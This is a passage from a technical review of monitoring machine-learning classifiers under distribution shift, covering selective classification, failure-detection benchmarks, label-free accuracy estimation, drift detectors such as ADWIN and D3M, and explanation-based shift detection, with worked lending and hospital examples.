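An operator who passes doubtful cases to staff needs a good ranking more than good calibration. In *selective classification*, the model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases it still decides, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

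Suppose the lender's model makes ten predictions, sorted here by confidence, and three of them are wrong.

| Cases accepted | Confidence of the last one | Last one correct? | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | no | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.93 | yes | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | yes | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | yes | 1 | 17% |
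| 7 | 0.79 | yes | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.71 | no | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.64 | yes | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | no | 3 | 30% |

If the model abstains on its three least certain cases, its error rate falls from 30% to 14%. Abstaining on more cases then raises the error rate, because the confident error in third place becomes a larger share of the remaining cases. The usual summary is the area under the curve, here the average of the ten error rates, 18.7%. The area would be 6.5% if the three errors had the lowest confidence, and would average 30% if the order were random.

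That area depends heavily on the few most confident errors. If the error in third place moves to first place, the area jumps from 18.7% to 33.7%, although only two correct predictions have changed places with it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the accepted errors by *all* cases instead of by the accepted ones. They call the result the generalized risk. Its average over the ten rows is 12%, and it rises only to 14% after the same move. For large samples, this average depends only on the model's accuracy *a* and the AUC of its confidence:

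$$\text{average generalized risk} = (1-\text{AUC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The choice of measure affects which methods look best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the top three changed with the measure on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the usual area measure gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and ranked its predictions less well by confidence, because the other method had made a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

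### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors

By 2022, several research communities were working on confidence scores and testing them in incompatible ways. Some tried to detect errors on data from the training distribution, while others tried to detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from outside it. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) judged these methods by the same standard, how well they find a classifier's wrong predictions. They compared twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers, a newer kind of image model.

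No method consistently beat softmax confidence. Softmax confidence, whether taken from a single pass or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on all the unshifted test sets and on all shifts except those that introduced new categories. The performance of some other methods varied widely between datasets. ConfidNet, an extra network trained to assess the classifier's predictions, reached an AUC of 0.96 on tissue images from familiar hospitals but only 0.71 on photographs from wildlife cameras. Softmax confidence reached 0.89 on both.

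The benchmark also showed how much the ranking can deteriorate under a shift. These are the results for softmax confidence from the convolutional networks:

| Dataset and shift | Accuracy before → after | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 76% → 73% | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Photographs, new subtypes of known categories | 93% → 64% | 0.94 → 0.78 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 94% → 74% | 0.89 → 0.71 |
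| CIFAR-10, image corruptions | 94% → 73% | 0.94 → 0.87 |

Accuracy fell by about 20 points for both the tissue images and the corrupted photographs, but the ranking worsened much more on the new hospital's tissue images. The AUC there was 0.71, about the same as in the ten-case example. By Traub and colleagues' formula, the average generalized risk for the tissue images rises from about 0.8% to 9%. If the AUC had stayed at 0.89, the risk would have risen to about 5.5%, so the weaker ranking accounts for roughly two fifths of the increase.

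Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the new images belonged to categories missing from training. The model can't classify such images correctly, so detecting an unfamiliar image also detects an error. Under other shifts, the model can still be right on unfamiliar images. Suppose it is wrong on 10 of 100 images from its old hospital and on 30 of 100 from a new one. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images flags all 100 from the new hospital and none from the old one. It catches 30 of the 40 errors but also flags 70 of the 160 correct predictions, so its AUC for detecting errors is only 0.66.

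Jaeger and colleagues found this pattern with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data. The distance had an AUC of 0.97 on house-number digits, which were absent from the training data, compared with 0.94 for softmax confidence. On new subtypes of the known categories in CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.82 for softmax confidence. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports the same mismatch in medical scans, where models outlined organs and tumours well on some shifted scans and failed on some familiar ones. An earlier benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), concluded that neither a score's calibration nor its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably indicates how well it detects errors.

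The experiments also gave little support to the idea that disagreement is especially useful on unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found that disagreement among dropout passes had no clear advantage under shift over the average entropy of the same passes. On tissue images from the new hospital, disagreement had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for average entropy. They didn't test ensembles of separately trained networks, which may behave differently.

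Rounding can also spoil the ranking, but this is much easier to fix. Vision transformers are often so confident that 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of their probabilities to exactly 1, so those cases cannot be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.86, and 16-bit storage lowered it to 0.69. An operator who logs confidences for monitoring should therefore calculate them in 64-bit precision.

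### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly agrees that softmax confidence is hard to beat. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) both draw this conclusion from earlier comparisons. The second also cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no score was best in every case.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report an exception. Confidence is calculated from the network's last layer, so it can miss changes in the internal features that barely affect the output. Shin and Kim add a measure of how typical those features are for the predicted category. The combined score matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests under shift, using five networks. This count doesn't measure how large the typical gain was. The largest gains came on natural shifts, not artificial corruptions.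 They chose all the settings using unshifted data, as an operator without new labels would have to.

In medical segmentation, the model labels every point in a scan, and the Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps the correct one, where 1 is perfect. *SegWithU* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.95 and 0.98 for five standard uncertainty methods on a set of heart scans. Test-time augmentation, which compares predictions on altered copies of a scan, had the highest AUC, but its Dice score was 0.66, compared with 0.91 for an ensemble, and its average selective risk was more than three times the ensemble's. A method can raise its AUC by adding many easily detected errors, even though these make the system worse.

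Both segmentation and error detection were much weaker when images were deliberately damaged. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), mild noise and blur cut the Dice score from 0.76 to 0.52 and the AUC for finding wrong pixels from 0.77 to 0.65. Severe damage cut the Dice score to 0.19 but left the AUC at about 0.65. Uncertainty still ranked pixels better than chance, but most pixels were wrong, so passing the least certain ones to a person removed few of the errors.

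*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that rejects all its errors before any correct predictions. The gap between them grew with the severity of the shift, both in artificial data and in tissue images from another hospital system. On unshifted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but didn't close the gap, whereas ensembles improved the ranking of cases by uncertainty. When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling can't change that ranking, so it doesn't help a lender choose which applications to review.

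One encouraging result concerns the choice of method. For models that locate where to click on a computer screen, *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between the orderings of uncertainty methods on different datasets. A method that does well on one dataset will therefore often do well on another, although its AUC may still fall. (Errors in generated text need different methods.)

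### Thresholds, chosen shifts and confident errors

To use a ranking as a monitor, the operator has to set a threshold, normally on old data. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, sets its thresholds on validation images kept separate from the test images. Jaeger and colleagues tested whether such a threshold still works after the data shift. They used ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate on accepted images below 15%. The error rate stayed below that limit on unshifted test images but exceeded it as corruption increased, first for the thresholds with looser safety margins. The filter would still appear to work to the operator while accepting more errors than intended.

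An operator can't use the benchmarks to predict how large this excess will be in practice, because the experimenters chose the shifts. An average over 16 corruptions gives blur the same weight as any other type, regardless of which faults a particular hospital's scanner is likely to have. The natural shifts are more realistic, but there are few of them, and their results range from no loss of ranking at new camera locations to a severe loss at a new hospital. The benchmarks also don't include a pure concept shift, which confidence cannot reveal.

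Even the best uncertainty scores leave some errors among the most confident predictions. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 classes absent from the training data. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. Lowering the threshold lets more errors through, and raising it soon sends many more cases to staff. In the ten-case example, the lender can avoid the confident error only by sending eight of the ten applications to staff.

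## Experiments: estimating accuracy and raising alarms from uncertainty

An operator can also combine the uncertainty scores of a whole month's predictions to estimate the month's accuracy or decide whether to raise an alarm. Individual scores can be less accurate for this than for catching single errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. But the relation between the scores and accuracy has to stay the same from month to month, which a benchmark for single errors doesn't test.

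### Counting the doubtful predictions

Mean confidence is the simplest estimate of accuracy, and it is too high whenever the model is overconfident. Garg and colleagues proposed a sturdier one, *average thresholded confidence*, in the same paper as their impossibility result. It has three steps:

1. Take old data with labels that the model did not train on, and apply temperature scaling to the confidences.
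2. Find the threshold that leaves as large a share of these predictions below it as the model got wrong.
3. On the new data, report the share of predictions above that threshold as the accuracy.

Suppose the lender's model was wrong on 120 of 1,000 past applicants, and exactly 120 of its predictions for those applicants had confidence below 0.68. If 190 of this month's 1,000 predictions have confidence below 0.68, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

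The threshold doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Of the 120 doubtful predictions, perhaps 70 were wrong and 50 right, and another 50 errors had confidence above 0.68. The count comes out correctly because the two fifties cancel. In general,

$$\text{estimated accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{confident and wrong}) - P(\text{doubtful and right})$$

If 80 of this month's 190 doubtful predictions are right and 130 of the confident ones are wrong, the true accuracy is 76%, and the estimate is 5 points too high.

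Only the order of the confidences matters here, so an overconfident model can still get a good estimate if its ranking stays the same. The method fails when a shift produces more confident errors. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) reports that the method works well on mild shifts, such as artificially corrupted images, but tends to overestimate accuracy on natural shifts. Overestimating is worse than underestimating because it gives the operator no reason to act.

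### Distance from the training data, and a second opinion

Roschewitz and Glocker trace these confident errors to inputs far from anything in the training data, where the network's confidence is unreliable. They therefore add a distance check. For each new image, they take the network's features just before the output layer and compute the average distance to the 25 nearest training images. They count a prediction as correct only if its confidence is above the usual threshold and this distance is below the 99th percentile of the distances for old validation images.

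The tests covered 13 image classification tasks, with 18 to 259 models for each. The estimates' average error was a median of 30% lower than with thresholded confidence alone, and the improvement was significant on all but one task. The median reduction compared with a newer confidence-based method was 27%.

The distance condition can only lower the estimated accuracy. This helps when a shift leaves the model overconfident, but it makes the estimate too low when the shift is harmless. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner whose images all look unfamiliar, the method counts them as errors even if the model still reads them correctly, and the estimated accuracy falls sharply. Jaeger and colleagues had already found that distance detects unfamiliar images much better than it detects wrong predictions.

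Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a second model to estimate a deployed model's accuracy. They run the new images through CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, and rescale its probabilities to match the deployed model's as closely as possible. They then average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving the more confident model more weight, and score how well the deployed model's probabilities agree with this average. Predictions that score below a threshold set on old labelled data count as errors.

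The estimated error rates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method, and the new method was best on 6 of 18 datasets. Replacing CLIP with a different general model raised the average to 7.3, worse than the existing method. These averages cover many shifts and some partly trained networks, so the estimates may be closer for a particular model. Still, an estimate that is typically 6 or 7 points off is a poor basis for deciding whether accuracy has dropped from 88% to 83%. A lender would also first have to find a general model trained on data relevant to its applicants.

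### Reweighting the old cases

If the mix of inputs has changed, old labels can help to correct the confidences. In the earlier example of applicants with 80% confidence, the model was correct for 90% of the home owners and 70% of the renters. If a campaign brings in only renters, an analyst can give the old owners a weight of zero and recompute the accuracy at that confidence level. The model's 80% then becomes 70%, and the mean of the corrected confidences is again a fair estimate of accuracy.

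Finding the weights is the hard part when there are many features. The usual way is to train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones and to give more weight to the old cases that it takes for new. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the full distributions. They cut each feature into ten bands, do the same for the model's predictions, and look for weights on the old cases that reproduce the share of new cases in every band. Many sets of weights would do this, and they choose the one closest to equal weights, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The solution has a simple form:

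$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_j))}$$

Φ(xᵢ) records which bands case i falls into, and ξ holds one number for each band. Each case's weight is therefore a product of factors, one for each band it falls into. The estimate is the weighted error on the old cases, whose labels are known.

With age as the only feature, this gives the ordinary importance weights. If the share of applicants under 30 rises from one fifth to two fifths, each of them gets a weight of 2 and everyone else gets 0.75. With more features, the method matches each one separately, so it could miss a shift of heavy debts toward people with low incomes. The prediction bands guard against this, because such a shift would spread out the model's risk scores.

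Amoukou and colleagues use bands because matching averages isn't enough. If the reweighted old values are −1 and 1 and the new ones are −2 and 2, both average zero, but a model with a cut-off at 1.5 separates the new values and not the old ones. They prove that the estimate is accurate if Φ can express every disagreement between two models of the class, and if some model in the class does well on both old and new data. For decision trees, the first condition would require a band for every region that any tree could define, which is far too many, so ten bands per feature are an approximation.

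They tested the approximation on 292 shifts, made by splitting income, credit and health records by one feature at a time. They sorted the shifts into four groups by severity, and in every group the estimates of the model's average error were within 1.4 points on average. Raising an alarm whenever the estimated error rose caught 76.5% of the harmful shifts, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Alarms based on weights from a classifier caught about as many (75.7%) but went off on 17.1% of the harmless shifts. One version of the method that Chen and colleagues built for sparse joint shift caught 79.1%, with a false-alarm rate of 17.8%.

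The gap was wider when the labels also shifted. After the share of positive outcomes rose from 20% to 50%, the estimates were off by 3 to 6 points, while those from the classifier's weights were off by 10 to 25. On US census records from different states and years, the method detected 97.8% of the shifts. It raised no false alarms, but none were possible because every shift was harmful.

Reweighting fails when the new data contain cases unlike any in the old data, and it then produces only the closest match possible with the old data. It also fails when cases with the same features have different outcomes in the old and new data.

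### When the data are wrong, not the world

Such a change in outcomes can come from a fault in the operator's own software. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros. Those users' risk of leaving hasn't changed.

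The experiment compared two ways to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged users who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport assumes that only the recorded features have changed, so it pairs each new record with a similar old one and uses the old record's label. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 samples.

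| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the records were zeroed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate under the change it assumes, but under the other change it is worse than assuming that nothing has changed. When both changes happen together, neither method beats that assumption. Using the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem, because a model may be very confident that a user with zero recorded listening will leave.

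The proposed remedy is to reproduce the fault on old, labelled data. If age is missing for 60% of new users and the software fills in 33, the tester replaces 60% of the old users' ages with 33. The tester then reweights the old users to match the new population, using only features that the fault couldn't have affected, and scores the model on the reweighted data. Repeating the calculation without the fault shows how much accuracy a repair would recover. Separating the effect of the fault from that of the change in population generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults. In the main experiments, though, the testers knew which fault had occurred. In practice, to identify the fault, the operator has to log whether each table lookup succeeded, how old each stored value is and which version of the software computed it.

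### Feeding uncertainty to a change detector

An operator who only wants to know when something has changed doesn't need to estimate accuracy. Change detectors were built to monitor a model's error rate, which requires labels, but some work on any stream of numbers. In 2021 Baier and co-authors proposed *Uncertainty Drift Detection*, which feeds the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout into the change detector ADWIN (adaptive windowing).

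ADWIN keeps a window of recent values. After each new value, it tries the possible ways of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part and compares their averages. In the basic version, for values between 0 and 1, it reports a change if the averages differ by at least

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum and δ sets the sensitivity. It then drops the older part, so that the window refills with data from after the change. With two halves of 500 values and δ = 0.002, the averages have to differ by 0.17. With δ = 10⁻²⁰ they have to differ by 0.33. The formula limits false alarms about the *average uncertainty*. It gives no guarantee about accuracy.

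Baier and co-authors used only one kind of uncertainty estimate. Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, compared five on seven streams of real data. They trained a network on the first 5% of each stream and fed the entropy of its later predictions, which can be computed without labels, into the drift detector ADWIN. At every alarm they retrained the network on labeled data from that first 5% plus the most recent 1% of the stream.

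The five methods were a plain network, dropout with 100 passes, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG and ASH. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights the network passes through during training, then averages the predictions of 100 networks drawn from it. ASH is a single network with the smallest 60% of the activations in a late layer set to zero.

The score is Matthews' correlation coefficient between predicted and true classes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table gives averages over five runs, with the number of retrainings in brackets.

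| Stream | Plain, never retrained | Plain | Dropout | Ensemble | SWAG | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.273 | 0.455 (36) | 0.460 (55) | 0.492 (50) | 0.460 (52) | 0.459 (35) |
| Electricity prices | 0.178 | 0.424 (11) | 0.421 (10) | 0.405 (10) | 0.419 (7) | 0.438 (10) |
| Time-lapse images | 0.532 | 0.537 (43) | 0.553 (48) | 0.527 (45) | 0.540 (52) | 0.539 (43) |
| Insects, abrupt | 0.471 | 0.519 (9) | 0.509 (8) | 0.503 (8) | 0.514 (6) | 0.508 (7) |
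| Insects, gradual | 0.087 | 0.241 (3) | 0.238 (3) | 0.241 (3) | 0.301 (4) | 0.231 (3) |
| Insects, gradual and abrupt | 0.304 | 0.530 (24) | 0.525 (26) | 0.518 (23) | 0.445 (25) | 0.531 (25) |
| Insects, gradual and recurring | 0.141 | 0.253 (18) | 0.247 (20) | 0.236 (18) | 0.302 (21) | 0.243 (20) |

The plain network performed about as well as the more elaborate methods. With retraining, it averaged 0.423 over the seven streams, while the others averaged between 0.417 and 0.426. The ensemble had the lowest average and took more than twice as long to run.

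Winter and colleagues had expected better calibration to improve detection. SWAG was clearly the best calibrated method on nearly all the streams, but its detection was no better. This makes sense because ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window. A network that is always ten points too confident is badly calibrated, but the excess is the same in both parts, so it cancels out.

### Would a calendar do as well?

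Retraining on fresh labels helps at almost any time, although on the time-lapse images 43 retrainings raised the plain network's score by only 0.005. Large gains over a network that never retrains therefore don't show that the alarms were well timed. To test the timing, Winter and colleagues ran a control for SWAG only, reported in the appendix. They retrained the network as many times as the detector had, but at equal intervals or at random.

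| Stream | Never | At alarms | Equal intervals | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.299 | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.380 |
| Electricity prices | 0.191 | 0.419 | 0.346 | 0.351 |
| Time-lapse images | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Insects, abrupt | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.459 | 0.484 |
| Insects, gradual | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.293 |
| Insects, gradual and abrupt | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
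| Insects, gradual and recurring | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.344 | 0.320 |

Retraining at equal intervals did clearly worse than retraining on alarms on three streams, better on two, and about the same on the other two. The average score over all seven rises from 0.293 without retraining to 0.411 with equal intervals and 0.426 with alarms. Retraining at equal intervals therefore achieves almost nine tenths of the gain seen with alarms, and the detector's timing adds the rest.

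The results behind this average varied between streams. On the gas sensors, retraining at alarms produced nearly twice the gain of retraining at equal intervals. On the abrupt insect stream, retraining at equal intervals left the network worse than no retraining. Plausibly, timing matters when the data change at a definite moment, and equal intervals work just as well when the data change slowly. Seven streams are too few to establish this, and the electricity stream doesn't obviously fit either description.

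The control also favors calendar-based retraining in one way, because it uses the number of retrainings that the detector triggered. But the detector had an advantage too, because its sensitivity δ varied by stream, from 0.1 on some to 10⁻²⁰ on the time-lapse images, and an operator without labels has no obvious way to find the right value for a new stream. The study also doesn't report detection and false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how many of the alarms followed an actual fall in accuracy.

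Pure concept shift leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so no value of δ would help ADWIN detect it. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit, but it requires labels because it monitors one minus the probability that the model gave to the *true* class. A shift that makes the model wrong and more confident is worse, because average uncertainty falls as errors rise. ADWIN would report the change, since it reacts to movement in either direction, but an operator who reads lower uncertainty as an improvement would ignore the report.

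### How D3M raises an alarm

D3M, the monitor whose guarantees the theory section examined, handles data in batches. Nguyen and colleagues divide its work into three stages.

The training step replaces the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which produces a normal distribution over the raw scores for each input instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability over that distribution.

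**Calibrate.** They draw a batch of old inputs that the network did not train on. For each input, they draw a set of raw scores, convert them to probabilities and use these to draw a class at random. They calculate the share of inputs whose drawn class differs from the deployed model's prediction, repeat this 5,000 times and keep the largest share. They do this for 1,000 batches to get 1,000 reference values.

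During deployment, they calculate the largest share for a batch of new inputs in the same way and raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the reference values. This stage needs neither labels nor the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on the device.

The working version is much closer to a confidence monitor than the word "disagreement" suggests. It draws a class separately for each input, so the classes in a draw don't come from a single coherent alternative model. Averaging over the drawn scores gives the deployed model's probabilities, so the chance that a drawn class differs from the prediction is exactly one minus the confidence. (This holds when the probabilities aren't rescaled before the draw, as on three of the four datasets.) If every prediction in a batch of 20 has 80% confidence, each draw differs from the predictions on 4 inputs on average, and the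 largest number of differences in any of 5,000 draws is usually 11 or 12. At 70% confidence, the largest number is usually 13 or 14.

D3M therefore has the same weakness as confidence. If a shift causes the model to make errors with high confidence, the drawn classes match the wrong predictions and D3M raises no alarm.

### What D3M detected

Nguyen and colleagues tested the monitor on three public datasets with shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from other hospitals, new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue images from a hospital outside the training data (Camelyon17). The table gives the percentage of batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs that each monitor flagged.

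| Monitor | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |
| Detectron | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| Ensemble entropy | 13 / 32 / 64 | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 |
| Old-or-new classifier | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |

Detectron, an earlier monitor, retrains models to disagree with the deployed one on the new batch while still fitting the training data, so it needs those data and much more computation. "Ensemble entropy" is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the entropies of an ensemble's predictions. The classifier's task is to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Four other baselines flagged at most 24% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and at most 89% of the Camelyon17 batches.

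The evidence for using uncertainty is strongest on the photographs. The new images look so much like the old ones that the classifier flagged only 4% of batches, below the 10% that the chosen false-alarm rate allows on unchanged data. All three monitors based on uncertainty or disagreement flagged at least two thirds of the batches of 50. On the heart disease records, the classifier did better than these monitors, flagging 98% of the batches of 50. Detectron was the most consistent across all three datasets.

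With batches of 200 inputs, D3M flagged at least 99% of bad batches on every dataset. Its results on small batches varied widely between training runs. The 69% on heart disease has a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs, so one hospital's copy might catch nearly every bad batch while another's might catch fewer than half.

Two choices in the experiment make these figures look better. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on unshifted data stayed below 10%, and they kept training until ten runs qualified. An operator could do the same, because checking for false alarms before release requires only old data. But they also chose the settings that gave the highest detection rate on the same shifts reported in the table, and an operator can't do that without knowing the coming shift. They acknowledge that D3M is sensitive to its settings, and this tuning may explain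 part of its large lead over ensemble entropy on Camelyon17.

The public datasets contain no harmless shifts, so the only test of needless alarms on changed data is a single harmless shift in the hospital records. The records come from seven hospitals, and the monitor checked batches of 200 patients. Over successive half-years, the model's performance held steady, and D3M kept its false-alarm rate low while the baselines raised more alarms.

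The harmful shift, towards older patients, was easier to detect. All the monitors detected it when Nguyen and colleagues mixed in growing numbers of patients aged over 85, but a histogram of ages would have too. About 0.8% of the patients aged 18 to 52 died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of those over 85. Even a model that gave every patient's true risk would be less confident about the older patients and wrong about them more often, so one can't tell from an alarm here whether the model has failed or the patients are harder to predict.

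## Experiments: explanations as a sign of drift and of shortcuts

After an uncertainty monitor raises an alarm, the operator still has to find out what changed. Attributions might identify the features responsible. Developers also use explanations to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. Researchers have tested both uses by planting a known change or shortcut and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

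### How the explanation-shift detector works

Mougan and colleagues treat the comparison of old and new attributions as a classification task:

1. Set aside some old data before training the model.
2. Compute Shapley values for the model's predictions on these held-out data and on the new data.
3. Label the held-out rows 0 and the new rows 1. On half of all the rows, train a logistic regression to predict this label from the attributions.
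4. Measure the regression's AUC on the other half. A value near 0.5 counts as no change.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, inspect the coefficients. The features with the largest ones did the most to separate new from old.

In the lender's risk score, each point of debt adds 0.5. If debts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 points, and their average rises from 30 to 36 while nothing else changes, the attributions for debt rise by 3 on average and the detector's AUC is about 0.64. Its coefficient for debt is positive and its coefficient for years in the job is close to zero, so the operator can tell that heavier debts are raising the scores. The operator still needs labels to check whether the higher scores are right.

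The sample size determines how close to 0.5 the AUC must be to count as "no change". With 1,000 test rows from each period, chance typically moves the AUC by about 0.013, and with 100,000 rows by about 0.001. A large lender will therefore detect trivial changes, as it does with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but the AUC shows how small they are.

### A new correlation between two inputs

The best-known test of the idea uses two normally distributed features whose correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to predict the product of the features plus a little noise, and drew 50,000 samples from before the change and 50,000 from after it. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the two features detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the features' attributions did (p = 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸).

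Those p-values are so small mostly because the samples are large. They correspond to a gap D of about 0.08 between the old and new attributions. With 1,000 samples from each period, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.001.

A joint test on the inputs would also have caught the change. The simplest one compares the correlations in the two periods. A rise from 0 to 0.2 is about 32 standard errors with 50,000 samples from each period, and 4.5 with 1,000. So the experiment shows that attributions beat tests of single features, but not that they beat tests of the inputs in general. Mougan and colleagues' summary of their comparisons lists joint input tests among the methods that find this shift.

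Even the predictions alone would have been enough to detect the change. A model that has learned the product predicts a positive for 50% of cases before the change and about 56% after it, an unmistakable difference in samples of this size.

But joint input tests, like single-feature ones, react to features that the model ignores. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairwise correlations, and many of them can change without affecting the model. To test whether monitoring predictions or attributions filters out such irrelevant changes, Mougan and colleagues added a third feature unrelated to the target and shifted it by one standard deviation. The input test detected the shift, while the tests on predictions and on attributions did not. In theory, a model could give a useless feature a tiny but detectable weight, but that didn't happen with these trees.

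Tests on predictions therefore also passed both trials, but attributions made detection more sensitive and helped identify which features were behind the drift. In another experiment, the target was the product of two features plus a third, independent one, and the correlation between the first two rose gradually. The detector reacted more strongly when it used attributions than when it used predictions, plausibly because the third feature adds unrelated variation to the predictions, whereas attributions keep its contribution in a separate column. The detector's coefficients were also clearly different from zero for the two correlated features and close to zero for the third.

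Part of the advantage of attributions over raw inputs may come from the choice of classifier. A logistic regression can detect a shift in averages. A new correlation between inputs leaves their averages unchanged but shifts the average attributions for a product of those inputs. A more flexible classifier, such as boosted trees, could find the correlation in the raw inputs without the model's attributions.

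### Census records from other states

Mougan and colleagues tested the detector on US census records. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied the detector to 2018 records from California, other states and Puerto Rico. California was closest to the unshifted baseline, and Puerto Rico was furthest from it.

To find the cause, they refitted the detector on 1,000 random subsets of the old data and 1,000 of the new, and measured how far each coefficient's distribution moved. In Puerto Rico, the coefficient for citizenship status moved most.

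The ranking of places depended on the task. When the model predicted employment, the AUC stayed below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico. When it predicted whether income exceeded $50,000, Kansas showed the largest shift, chiefly because of place of birth, race and working hours. This supports the claim that the detector measures shift relative to a particular model, since the result for the same population can change with the model.

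However, these results don't show that the detector finds failures. The records include the correct answers, so Mougan and colleagues could have checked whether the model was less accurate where the AUC was higher, but they reported no such comparison.

### Stable rankings while performance falls

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, compared attributions with performance. They trained random forests and boosted trees on a US survey of household spending, three public datasets on crime and credit, and synthetic data. They then altered the test inputs, either by adding Gaussian noise or by multiplying each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifting it ("uniform noise"). They ranked the features before and after this change by average absolute Shapley value, computed with TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models.

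The table shows some of the 22 runs. AUC here measures how well the model itself separates the two classes.

| Data, noise and model | Model's AUC, before → after | Top three features still in the top three | Still in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, Gaussian, forest | 0.870 → 0.870 | 3 | 3 |
| Spending, uniform, forest | 0.870 → 0.866 | 3 | 1 |
| Spending, uniform, boosted trees | 0.854 → 0.795 | 3 | 3 |
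| Synthetic, Gaussian, forest | 0.947 → 0.846 | 3 | 3 |
| Synthetic, Gaussian, boosted trees | 0.960 → 0.840 | 3 | 3 |
| Communities and crime, uniform, forest | 0.902 → 0.811 | 1 | 0 |

Zafar and colleagues count the top row as a limitation of TreeSHAP because the inputs shifted and the ranking didn't change. But a monitor meant to detect failures should give this result, since the model's performance didn't drop.

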